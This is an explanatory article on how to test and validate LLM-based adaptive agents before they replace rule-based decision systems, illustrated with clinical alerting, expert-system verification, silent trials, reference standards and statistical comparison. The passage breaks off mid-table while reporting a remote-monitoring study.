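# Validating adaptive AI agents against the rule-based systems they replace

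## What a rule-based system is and what an adaptive agent is

A rule-based system, or rulebook, is software that makes decisions using explicit conditions that people have written, such as a decision tree, a threshold or a set of if-then rules. Hospitals use rulebooks to sort patients by urgency, and banks use them to stop suspicious payments. Vendors now offer AI agents for the same work that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some agents keep changing after installation, because they store information from earlier cases and use it in later ones. An organisation that wants to replace its rulebook with an agent has to show that the agent is good enough, but many of the usual ways to show this rely on a person being able to read the software's logic.

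### How a rulebook decides

In a hypothetical clinic, patients measure their blood pressure at home and send in the readings. The clinic has an ordered list of three rules and applies the first one that fits each case.

1. If the systolic pressure (the upper number) is below 90, mark the patient urgent. A nurse calls the same day.
2. If the systolic pressure is at least 20 points lower than at the previous reading, mark the patient for review within two weeks.
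3. Otherwise, file the reading.

On Tuesday a woman of 71 sends in a blood pressure reading of 86 over 54. The reading meets the condition in line 1, so the program puts her on the urgent list and stops. If her upper number had been 91, after 97 the day before, line 1 would have failed because 91 is not below 90, line 2 would have failed because the drop is only 6, and line 3 would have filed the reading. Nothing else about her affects the result, including her tablets, her usual pressure and what she told the nurse last week, because no line mentions it.

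Working rulebooks are longer but contain similar rules. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI agent for home monitoring with fixed rules that include a systolic pressure below 90, a drop of 20 from the previous reading, and three raised readings among the last ten. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were more ambitious. Mycin diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood, and Xcon configured computer equipment to a customer's order. *Artificial intelligence* (Spector, 2022) describes their main parts as a knowledge base of rules and general facts, a store of facts about the case at hand, and an inference engine, which works out which rules apply and picks one when several do. To justify a conclusion, such a system typically lists the rules it used. It does not learn, so people have to edit the rules whenever the knowledge behind them changes.

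### How an agent handles the same reading

An agent handles the same reading of 86 over 54 differently. The software passes the reading to a language model, along with written instructions and a list of tools, which are small programs the model can call. The model first requests the past month's readings. The software runs the query and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues. The readings show that her pressure has been between 85 and 92 for weeks. A second request shows that she takes two heart drugs that lower blood pressure, with no recent change of dose. A third retrieves the notes. In the spring, her cardiologist wrote that pressures in the high eighties were acceptable as long as she felt well, but yesterday she told a nurse on the phone that she had nearly fainted getting out of bed. The model then writes that a low pressure is usual for this patient, but near-fainting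 on standing suggests that her pressure is now too low for her and the cardiologist's condition no longer holds, and it marks her urgent.

The two systems therefore agree on Tuesday. If the same reading had come in on Monday morning, before the phone call, the rulebook would have marked it urgent, as it does whenever her reading is below 90, but the agent might well have filed it instead.

Kim and colleagues report a real case with some of these features, in which a 68-year-old patient already taking a drug to raise blood pressure had a reading of 80 over 57. The agent had 21 tools available and made 23 calls. It found that the patient's systolic pressure had dropped from 95 to 80 within 45 minutes of exercise, and it classed the reading as an emergency, as most of the clinicians did. A threshold of 90 would also have caught this reading, but the agent added a reason specific to the patient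 and a judgement of how quickly someone should act.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a system with a model, tools and instructions, in which the model controls the work by choosing the next tool and determining when the job is done. This definition excludes simple chatbots and programs that use a language model once to label a message.

Engineers call everything around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and traces the spread of this formula to early 2026. In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), the harness includes instructions, tools, the logic that passes work from step to step, fixed checks that run regardless of the model's output, and settings such as the degree of randomness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the term has no single definition,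 and that some writers reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the agent runs. The broad sense is more useful for testing because instructions, tools, memory and workflow all shape the agent's decisions. If a clinic rewrites a paragraph of the instructions, it has a different agent from the one it tested, even though the model is the same.

### What "reasoning from principles" claims

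People often describe agents as reasoning from principles. They mean that an agent derives its answer from the aims of the work (keep patients safe, don't waste the nurses' time) and from general knowledge (what near-fainting can mean), without a rule written for that case. OpenAI makes a version of this claim about payment fraud, comparing a rules engine to a checklist and an agent to "a seasoned investigator" who notices suspicious activity even where no clear rule has been broken.

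OpenAI's claim would need testing even if OpenAI didn't sell the models. It has two parts. The first is that no rule covered the case, which we can partly check by reading the harness. The instructions in Kim and colleagues' study contained definitions of each level of urgency, examples, a list of facts that must not justify an alarm on their own, and tie-breaker rules. In one case the agent's written reasoning cited the tie-breaker between "urgent" and "emergency". So some of what looks like judgement was the agent applying a rule written in ordinary prose.

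The other part, that the argument produced the answer, is harder to check. The model generates both as text, so it can give a sound argument for an answer it reached in some other way, for instance through a resemblance to cases in the training text. Changing the case might settle the question, though reading more arguments will not. If the agent gives the phone call as its reason, deleting the call from the record ought to change the decision.

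### Three properties that people run together

An agent differs from a rule-based system in up to three ways, and each creates a different problem for testers. First, the agent is not written as rules, so nobody can point to the line that put the patient on the urgent list. Second, it may answer differently on repeated runs, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. Third, it may change over time, so that a case comes out one way in March and another in June because of something the agent encountered in April.

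The standard regulatory vocabulary blurs the difference between being repeatable and being fixed. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. The current FDA glossary still joins the two conditions. The 2019 examples of locked algorithms include decision trees and "complex classifiers", which shows that an algorithm can be locked without being rule-based, since a classifier that learned from data may contain no rule a person wrote and still be repeatable and fixed.

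A system can also be locked without being repeatable. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, observes that locked AI generally repeats its results but may not if it contains non-deterministic algorithms. (NIST, the US standards institute, calls an algorithm deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same outputs.) A frozen agent, one whose model and harness both stay the same, is an example. Kim and colleagues ran their frozen agent five times on each of 100 readings, with no memory carried between runs, and deliberately left the model's randomness at its default setting. All five runs agreed on 83 of the readings.

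| System | Not written as rules | May answer differently on repeated runs | Changes with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | no | no | no |
| Frozen classifier | yes | no | no |
| Frozen agent | yes | yes | no |
| Adaptive agent | yes | yes | yes |

The last column covers only changes that come from use, meaning from the cases the system handles and the corrections users make. It leaves out the edits people make to a rulebook.

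The second and third properties are harder to handle together than separately. If an examiner reruns last month's case on a frozen agent and gets a different answer, the difference is due to chance, and enough reruns will show how often each answer comes up. With an adaptive agent, the difference could be due to chance or to a change in the agent, and the examiner can't tell which from a single rerun. The examiner would need to run both versions many times, which requires a saved copy of the old one.

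An adaptive agent is an agent built on a language model whose later decisions change because of what it encountered in use. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, note that a model's parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, typically remain fixed after deployment, and that the change can occur in memory, tools, stored skills or workflow instead. Meta (2026), for example, runs a compliance agent in which experts' corrections become edits to text files, with no retraining. The FDA's 2019 paper divides adaptation into learning, when the system works out a change, and updating, when the new version goes into use. This distinction is useful because it leaves room to test a change before it goes into use.

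### Verification, validation and certification

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. NIST's *verification* entry, which follows the international quality standard ISO 9000, describes this as confirming through objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Validation is checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it, and NIST's *validation* entry ties the requirements to a specific intended use. SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineering, gives shorter definitions. Its *Verification (glossary)* entry defines the test as whether "the system was built right", and its *Validation (glossary)* entry as whether "the right system was built".

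The clinic's rulebook could pass verification and still fail validation. Verifying line 1 takes minutes. A tester enters 89 and checks that the patient appears on the urgent list, then enters 90 and checks that she does not. Validation means finding out whether a cut-off of 90, with these patients and their home cuffs, identifies the people who need a call that day without giving the nurses too many calls to people who don't.

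Testers can verify less of an agent than of a rule-based system. If the specification reads "consider the patient's history and escalate where appropriate", there is little to verify, because the agent's job is to decide what is appropriate. Parts of the harness still have exact specifications (the tool must return this patient's record and nobody else's), and testers can verify those as they would any other software. For the decision itself, they must rely mostly on validation. The term can cause confusion because AI developers often use "validation" for the stage at which they compare and tune candidate models, a sense the FDA avoids because its regulations define the term differently.

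Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that the evidence is enough to allow use. The meaning varies by field. In computer security, NIST's *certification* entry describes an assessment made in support of accreditation, so there the word covers the examination that comes before the decision. In either sense, a certificate applies to the system that the assessors examined, and an adaptive agent may soon differ from that system.

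### Why organisations want to replace rulebooks, and why they hesitate

OpenAI's guide names three kinds of work where an agent may be worth building. The first is full of exceptions and judgement calls, such as approving refunds. The second relies on a set of rules so large that every update is costly or likely to introduce errors. The third depends on free text, such as an insurance claim or, in the clinic, the note about nearly fainting. Although OpenAI sells agents, it adds that a deterministic solution may be enough for a task that fits none of these.

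People have long complained about the upkeep of rule-based systems. Spector points out that writing an expert system can occupy an organisation's best experts for long periods. Northeastern University's *Context Matters* (2026), a post on assigning invoices to the right accounts, argues that hand-written rules for that job would have been incomplete, hard to maintain and likely to fail on the variety of real invoices. The agent it recommends may still call a rules engine for tax, so an organisation that replaces its rulebook with an agent can keep some of the rules.

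There are also good reasons for the hesitation. When the FDA published its 2019 paper, the AI devices it had cleared or approved were typically locked, and the agency acknowledged that its traditional approach was not designed for systems that adapt. Meta is enthusiastic about its compliance agent but still recommends keeping a human in the loop by default in compliance, financial risk assessment and security review. A hospital or bank also has to justify individual decisions to a patient's family or a court, sometimes years later, and saying that the system weighed the whole record is a weak justification if nobody can show how it did so.

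### What a rulebook lets an examiner do

An examiner can read all of a rule-based system's decision logic. The clinic's logic is three lines long, and a nurse with no software training could see that line 1 doesn't account for the patient's usual blood pressure. An examiner can also read an agent's instructions, but they only partly determine what it decides.

An examiner can reproduce a rule-based system's results. The same current and previous readings give the same result on any day and on any machine that runs the program correctly, so one run per case is enough.

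An examiner can trace a rule-based system's decision. The woman is on the urgent list only because 86 is below the threshold of 90. An agent leaves a log of tool calls, which shows what it looked up, and a written argument, which may not reflect how it reached its decision.

An examiner can also see what changed in a rule-based system. If someone moves the threshold from 90 to 95, a comparison of the two versions shows one altered number, and the examiner can tell that the change affects exactly those patients with readings from 90 up to, but not including, 95. Meta's agent keeps part of this advantage because its knowledge is stored in text files with a recorded history, so a reviewer can see every edit. However, the reviewer cannot tell from a new sentence alone which future cases will be decided differently because of it.

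## How rule-based systems are tested, and how they fail anyway

People write out a rulebook's conditions in full, so testers can find some of its faults without running any cases. Other faults appear only when the rules are applied to real patients and run alongside the rest of a hospital's software.

### Gaps, conflicts and rules that never apply

Suppose the clinic decides to use patients' symptoms as well as their cuff readings. It asks each patient whether she has felt faint since her last reading, and replaces its ordered list with four rules that the program may apply in any order.

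- Rule A: if the systolic pressure is below 90, call today.
- Rule B: if the pressure has dropped by 20 or more and the patient has not felt faint, review within two weeks.
- Rule C: if the pressure has dropped by 20 or more and the patient has felt faint, call today.
- Rule D: if the pressure is not below 90 and has not dropped by 20, and the patient has not felt faint, file the reading.

Each rule looks sensible alone. But three yes/no conditions make eight combinations, and a table of all eight shows how the rules work together.

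| Row | Below 90 | Dropped by 20 or more | Felt faint | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | A, C | call today |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | A, B | call today / review in two weeks |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | A | call today |
| 4 | yes | no | no | A | call today |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | C | call today |
| 6 | no | yes | no | B | review in two weeks |
| 7 | no | no | yes | none | none |
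| 8 | no | no | no | D | file |

To find a conflict, a tester looks for a row where two rules apply and give different results. In row 2, a patient whose pressure is low and has dropped sharply, but who feels fine, gets two incompatible instructions. To find a gap, the tester looks for a row where no rule applies. In row 7, the program has no instruction for a patient who feels faint although both measurements look normal. In row 1, two rules give the same result, which does no harm until someone edits one and forgets the other. Doctors must decide the right answers because the table doesn't contain them. They might decide to call the patient in row 2 today and review the patient in row 7 within two weeks.

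The clinic's old list had no conflicts or gaps, but only because the program stopped at the first matching line and the last line covered everyone else. Ordered lists can still contain unreachable rules. If someone had added "below 80, send an ambulance" after line 1, it would never have applied, because line 1 already covered every reading below 90.

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, automated this kind of table for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised Stanford doctors on chemotherapy. One table covered a single drug and had three conditions: blood counts, the treatment cycle and recent radiation. Two of the eight combinations had no rule, and a third had two rules that gave different doses. When a rule was missing, the program drafted it in English and left the dose blank for the expert to fill in. An expert still had to review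 the program's findings, because some combinations are impossible, such as a pregnant man, and some overlaps are deliberate. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a similar program that also looks for circular rules and unreachable clauses.

These checks find many faults but not all. *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Preece, Talbot and Vignollet) used a system of 207 rules for managing satellite batteries. Experienced developers planted about 25 plausible faults in each of three copies. A consistency checker, a simple completeness checker and a set of test cases each found over 30% of the faults, and together they found over 70%. The completeness checker caught almost all the deleted rules. Wrong numbers were hard to catch, partly because the test cases did not include values at the thresholds.

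### Tracing and coverage

A wrong number creates neither a gap nor a conflict. If a programmer at the clinic typed 80 where the doctors had agreed on 90, every row of the table would still have the same rules. To find the error, someone has to compare the rule with its source or test a reading of 89.

The comparison matters more when software drafts the rules. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn medical guidelines on headache, back pain and prostate cancer into decision trees, then checked every tree by hand. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet. A tree that requires three criteria instead of two is wrong, even though it is consistent. The model was also less precise about time limits, such as symptoms lasting more than a certain number of weeks.

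Aircraft software requires stricter tracing. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how this worked under DO-178B, the aviation guidance of the time. Developers wrote tests for every requirement, then looked for code that those tests had never run, because such code might do something nobody had asked for.

Coverage measures how much of the logic the tests have exercised. After the repairs, the clinic calls a patient today if her pressure is below 90, or if it has dropped by 20 and she has felt faint. Two tests, rows 1 and 8, are enough to produce both a yes and a no for every condition and for the decision itself. But if the programmer had written "and" in place of "or", the program would still pass both tests, even though it would call only patients who met all three conditions.

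Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a stronger measure that would expose this mistake. It requires testers to show, for each condition, that changing it alone changes the decision. Four tests do this for the clinic:

1. In row 5, the pressure has dropped and the patient feels faint, so the clinic calls today.
2. Row 7 differs from row 5 only in the drop, and there is no call today.
3. Row 6 differs from row 5 only in the faintness, and again there is no call today.
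4. Row 2 differs from row 6 only in the low pressure, and the clinic calls today.

The program with the misplaced "and" fails in row 5. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The saving is small with three conditions, but Hayhurst and colleagues cite software from five aircraft systems in which two decisions had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 independent conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Even so, DO-178B required MC/DC only for level A software, the most critical kind.

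Testers also run regression tests, which repeat old cases after each change to see whether it has broken anything that used to work. Suwa and colleagues describe a version of this in EMYCIN, an early tool for building expert systems. EMYCIN compared a system's result for a case with a stored correct result and explained where the reasoning had gone wrong.

Regression tests can also be used on AI agents, although testers have to run each case several times because the answers vary. The checks for gaps and conflicts can't be applied to an agent's own judgements, and neither can MC/DC, because they all require a list of conditions. Nobody can list the conditions under which an agent reading free-text notes will mark a patient urgent.

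### Whether the advice is any good

All these tests are forms of verification. Even full MC/DC coverage would not show whether 90 is a sensible threshold. To validate the advice, testers need evidence from outside the rulebook.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) looked for such evidence in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, which tested the Mycin expert system on ten patients with meningitis. Their earlier study of blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the best treatment. This time, a doctor unfamiliar with Mycin's methods chose difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Mycin, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per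 case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions in random order, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

The judges rated Mycin's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. Mycin and three of the five specialists also prescribed drugs that covered the infection each patient turned out to have.

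This is decent evidence that Mycin prescribed about as well as the specialists, but weaker evidence that it was better, since it beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. Everyone also scored low. Other specialists rejected the Stanford specialists' advice more than 40% of the time. In one case, four judges prescribed penicillin, as Mycin had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked Mycin's choice unacceptable. If experts disagree this much, their judgement is an unreliable reference standard (the answer that a test treats as correct).

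Yu and colleagues did not test whether using Mycin would improve patients' care, but their method is still useful for an organisation considering an agent. The judges rated Mycin's prescriptions without looking at its rules, so they could have rated an agent's prescriptions the same way.

### Rules that stop working

A test like this checks a system at one moment, but hospital rules run for years inside other software that keeps changing. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures in the alert rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

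One rule triggered an alert for doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid, for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Alerts continued for patients already on the drug, who kept the old code, but never appeared for patients who started later. The number of alerts fell slowly, and nobody noticed until February 2013, when a researcher tried to demonstrate the alert and it didn't appear. The team fixed the rule the next day. They estimated that 9,774 alerts had failed to appear, though several of these could have been for the same patient.

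A check of the rule's logic would not have found this fault, because the rule was as consistent as it had ever been.

The rule for lead screening in two-year-olds failed because someone edited it, apparently by accident. The edit added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status but left their values blank, so the rule could never apply. The rule stayed broken for 850 days and failed to trigger an estimated 177,000 alerts. A static check might well have helped, since the consistency checker that Preece and colleagues used looks for conditions that are always false. A regression test would probably have caught the error too, but the hospital had no process for retesting rules that nobody had meant to change.

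The other two failures produced too many alerts. In one, after a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders about mammograms and cholesterol tests. In the other, a drug-classification service failed after a reboot, and the system advised doctors to start heart patients on drugs, such as aspirin, that they were already taking. Users reported both problems quickly. They are much less likely to report an alert that fails to appear, which helps explain why the amiodarone fault lasted more than three years.

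The lead-screening case also shows that an examiner can easily see what changed in a rule-based system only if someone has kept both versions of the rule. The hospital's hand-kept change log showed no edit to the rule since 2006, and a fault in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the edits. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

Other hospitals have had these problems too. Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers at US healthcare organisations, and 27 of the 29 who replied had experienced at least one malfunction. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. *Clinical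 decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) added nine malfunctions involving the way a patient takes a drug, including both missed cases and false alarms.

A rule can go wrong even when nobody has changed the software. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of alerts about patients without the right isolation precautions for their infection rose sharply in April 2023. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the alert. Around that time, however, the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

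### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most of the alerts that interrupt them. Al Wahsh and colleagues studied about 1,500 such alerts in Mayo's hospitals in the first half of 2023, excluding warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest about 75%. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital also overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about "very severe" drug interactions between 2019 and 2021.

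Override rates depend partly on how easy an alert is to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compares three levels of alert at a specialist hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped about 1%.

An override doesn't prove the rule was wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that doctors overrode more than half of the alerts that recommended blood pressure treatment for kidney patients, often because they wanted to repeat the measurement or talk to the patient first. An alert can also be useful without changing the treatment. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026), a Geneva hospital study, found that warnings about a heart-rhythm risk prompted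 doctors to monitor patients more often than to change their drugs.

Still, many overridden alerts seem to be false alarms. When pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed overrides, they made a recommendation in only 3.2% of them. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* reports that most alerts in another system were correct in content but many were irrelevant to the patient. The rules ran as written but didn't fit the case. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss the alerts that matter.

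Evidence that alerts improve care is thin. *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations* reports a randomised trial in which a commercial system sent doctors about 14,400 messages, roughly 95% of which led to no change in care. The system slightly reduced potentially inappropriate care, changing practice for about 4 patients in 100. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched for studies up to the end of 2024, starts from the position that the effect of interaction checking on patients is "unproven".

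### The rulebook as a yardstick

An organisation that compares an agent with its rulebook is therefore often using a benchmark whose value nobody has measured. If it treats the rulebook's output as the correct answer, it rewards the agent for repeating false alarms and penalises it for catching what a broken rule missed. At the Brigham in 2010, for example, an agent that suggested a lead test for a two-year-old would have been marked as raising a false alarm because the rule for that test was broken. The agent would also replace more than the rulebook, because in practice the existing system includes the clinicians who decide which alerts to ignore.

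However, people can find a rulebook's faults and correct them one by one. Adding one drug code brought the thyroid alerts back. The teaching hospital traced false alarms to a screening interval that was too broad and to missing patient data, such as heart-rhythm measurements. It also found that one combination of blood thinners accounted for half of all the warnings. At Mayo, a panel of experts reviewed the most overridden alerts and explained why staff ignored them. One alert, for example, appeared when a doctor opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished checking it.

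A faulty rule can be repaired only after somebody notices the fault, and even the aspirin problem, which users reported almost immediately, took several weeks to trace. Some bad alerts also stay in place because an organisation can't simply remove them. Mayo's panel found several that existed to meet regulatory requirements. But an agent that stopped suggesting thyroid tests would be harder to repair, because engineers might find no single wrong line to correct, and a new instruction could change its decisions about other patients.

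## Comparing an agent with the rulebook on the same cases

To decide whether an agent should replace its rulebook, the clinic has to count both systems' mistakes on the same patients, using a standard that comes from neither system. It would choose a set of readings, run both systems on all of them, pair the answers, and have experts settle the disagreements without knowing which system gave which answer. It would then check the result against a limit written down before the test. A mistake in any of these steps can favour one of the systems.

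### Choosing the cases and running both systems

A test built from the rulebook's urgent list is convenient, but it cannot include cases the rulebook missed, because the rulebook flagged every patient on the list. A run of consecutive readings, including those the program filed without flagging, can include missed cases. It also keeps the normal share of unremarkable readings, which cause most false alarms.

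Cases written for a test can also give misleading results. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs that sort patients by urgency. The best program got 87.1% of one set of 45 written cases right, but only 75.1% of a set that other researchers had written. It still caught every emergency in the new set, but it treated too many ordinary cases as urgent.

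Parallel running means feeding live cases to the new system while the old one still decides. Hospitals often call this shadow mode or a silent trial, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patients' care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an example from the UK's National Health Service. The radiologists could not see the AI's output, so it could not delay care or influence their reading of the X-rays. The team used the results to choose settings and prepare a safety case. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* quotes a researcher who wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

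A silent trial has limits because nobody acts on the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can measure accuracy and expose technical faults, but can't directly show whether a tool saves staff time. A silent trial also raises an ethical problem if the hidden system detects a real emergency. The clinic should decide in advance who will look at such cases and when they will step in, even though stepping in slightly disturbs the experiment.

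Replaying old cases is quicker than waiting for new ones, but the agent may see information that nobody had at the time. If the record of the woman with the reading of 86 over 54 includes a hospital admission on Wednesday, an agent that sees it will seem better at judging her condition on Tuesday than it really is. Kim and colleagues prevented this in their remote-monitoring study by attaching the time of the reading to every tool call, so the agent could retrieve only earlier data.

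Besides running each case several times, the clinic should freeze the agent for the length of the test. If the agent kept learning during the parallel run, it would be a different system by the end of the month, and its final score would be an average over versions that no longer exist. It would also be learning from a clinic where nurses act on the rulebook's decisions rather than the agent's.

### Three reference standards and what each one hides

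The rulebook's own output is the easiest reference standard to obtain, but it counts every improvement as an error, as the broken lead-screening rule would have done. In Kim and colleagues' study, the fixed rule flagged 250 readings as urgent, but a panel of clinicians thought that only 102 of these needed action. If the rule had defined which cases were urgent, an agent that agreed with the panel on every reading would have caught just 41% of them. The same thing happens when a guideline's authors write the reference answers, as in Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues' *ALLMTS* (2026), where a language model working without the guideline scored 47%.

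*The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends reporting "agreement" when comparing a new test with an imperfect one, because terms that imply a known truth could mislead. Agreement is the right goal where the rule is itself the requirement, such as a legal age limit, but not for a blood pressure threshold, which is only a rough way to find people who need help.

Experts can recognise an improvement, but they often disagree. In Kim and colleagues' study, two clinicians grading the same reading on a four-level scale chose the same level 59.7% of the time. When clinicians graded a reading again, they matched their own earlier grade 75.8% of the time on average. One clinician rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies and another 16%. The agent's score also depends on how researchers combine these judgements. It caught 88.5% of the cases that needed action according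 to the majority of three clinicians, but 80% of those that needed it according to the most worried of the three.

The third possible standard is what happened to the patient later. This outcome takes time to arrive and is altered by the decision itself, although it seems the most objective standard. If a nurse's call leads the woman's doctor to reduce a drug and she never faints, the call looks like a false alarm. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with transfers to intensive care. A rise in transfers can mean that more patients are getting worse or that staff are acting sooner. In one trial it cites, unexpected transfers increased while the risk of death fell.

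Recorded outcomes can also favour whichever system staff act on. During parallel running, nurses phone the patients the rulebook flags and find out which of them are ill. They don't phone patients flagged only by the agent, so illness in those patients may never be recorded. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* gives a screening example in which one test identified 43 people with the disease, but the researchers would have observed only 23 of them because the rest never had the definitive examination. The bias was large enough to make the worse test look better.

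Staff's choices can also distort comparisons of outcomes. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that, among patients with AI alerts, 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But staff chose which patients to reassess or treat, and although the researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, they could not adjust for everything a nurse notices at the bedside.

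For most clinics, an expert panel is probably the least bad of the three, as long as the clinic also publishes how often the experts disagreed. Outcomes are still a useful check. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier event correlated with the outcome in silent trials, which shortens the wait.

### Why only the disagreements show which system is better

Suppose 100 of the clinic's readings needed action. Both systems caught the same 80 and missed the same 5. The agent alone caught 11, and the rulebook alone caught 4.

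| | Rulebook caught it | Rulebook missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent caught it | 80 | 11 |
| Agent missed it | 4 | 5 |

The agent missed 9 cases (4 alone and 5 that the rulebook also missed), and the rulebook missed 16 (11 alone and the same 5). The difference of 7 comes entirely from the cases in which the systems disagreed (11 − 4). The 85 cases in which they agreed don't affect the difference, whatever the correct answers were, because two systems that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses the same kind of table to calculate the uncertainty in the difference between two tests.

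The disagreements also determine how strong the evidence is. If the two systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 15 tosses would give a split of 11 to 4 or more lopsided about 12% of the time. So the agent's lead of 7 cases is weak evidence. The same lead from a 7 to 0 split would be much more convincing, because coin tosses would produce a split that lopsided less than 2% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

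This saves the experts a lot of work, because they can concentrate on the cases where the systems differ. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* used a related shortcut. Only women with at least one positive test had a reference diagnosis, but that was enough to calculate how many times more disease one test found than another. Because there were three tests, the researchers could also assume that almost nobody with the disease had tested negative on all of them. The clinic has only two systems and can't assume this, so it should also give the experts a random sample of the cases where both systems filed the reading. Otherwise it won't learn about the patients both of them missed.

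The experts should grade each case from the patient's record before they see either system's answer. Even with the names removed, they would know which system wrote which answer, because an agent writes a paragraph of argument and a rulebook produces a single line. A fluent argument might also persuade them. The Mycin evaluation avoided this by mixing the program's prescriptions with those of human prescribers.

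### Fixing the margin before the test

A clinic may accept slightly more missed cases in return for far fewer false alarms. Before the comparison, it sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance it will accept from a replacement. If the margin for missed cases is 5 percentage points, the clinic will accept an agent that misses up to 5 more patients than the rulebook out of every 100 who need action.

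The clinic calculates a confidence interval, a range of differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. The agent passes only if the whole range lies below the margin of 5. A measured difference below 5 isn't enough, because a small test can produce one by luck.

This is stricter than looking for a statistically significant difference and finding none. Suppose a test includes only 20 patients who needed action, and the agent misses two of them while the rulebook misses one. The difference isn't significant, but the test is so small that the agent might be far worse. The burden of proof should be on the replacement, though the number of cases needed to meet it is a serious obstacle when errors are very rare.

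The clinic should set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, because a single accuracy score can hide a bad trade-off between them. It should write both limits down before anyone sees the results, because it is easy to justify the agent performing worse than the rulebook once the size of the difference is known.

### An agent against two baselines in remote monitoring

Kim and colleagues published the most detailed worked example in March 2026. They took 500 readings that 340 patients had sent from home on one weekday, using blood pressure cuffs, oxygen sensors and scales. The patients were 70 years old on average, and nearly a third had heart failure. Three clinicians from a group of six graded each reading as an emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue. The researchers left out 33 readings on which all three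 clinicians chose different levels. At least two of the three clinicians graded 104 of the other 467 as needing action, which meant urgent or an emergency.

The researchers compared the agent with two baselines. The fixed rule combined thresholds from clinical guidelines with a modified NHS early-warning score, and used whichever result was more severe. The adaptive statistical baseline compared each reading with the same patient's past 30 days and flagged values far from her average. Its limits moved with the patient's readings, but its formula never changed, so it was much simpler than an adaptive agent.

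| System | Missed cases (of 104) | False alarms (of 363) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 12 | 52 |
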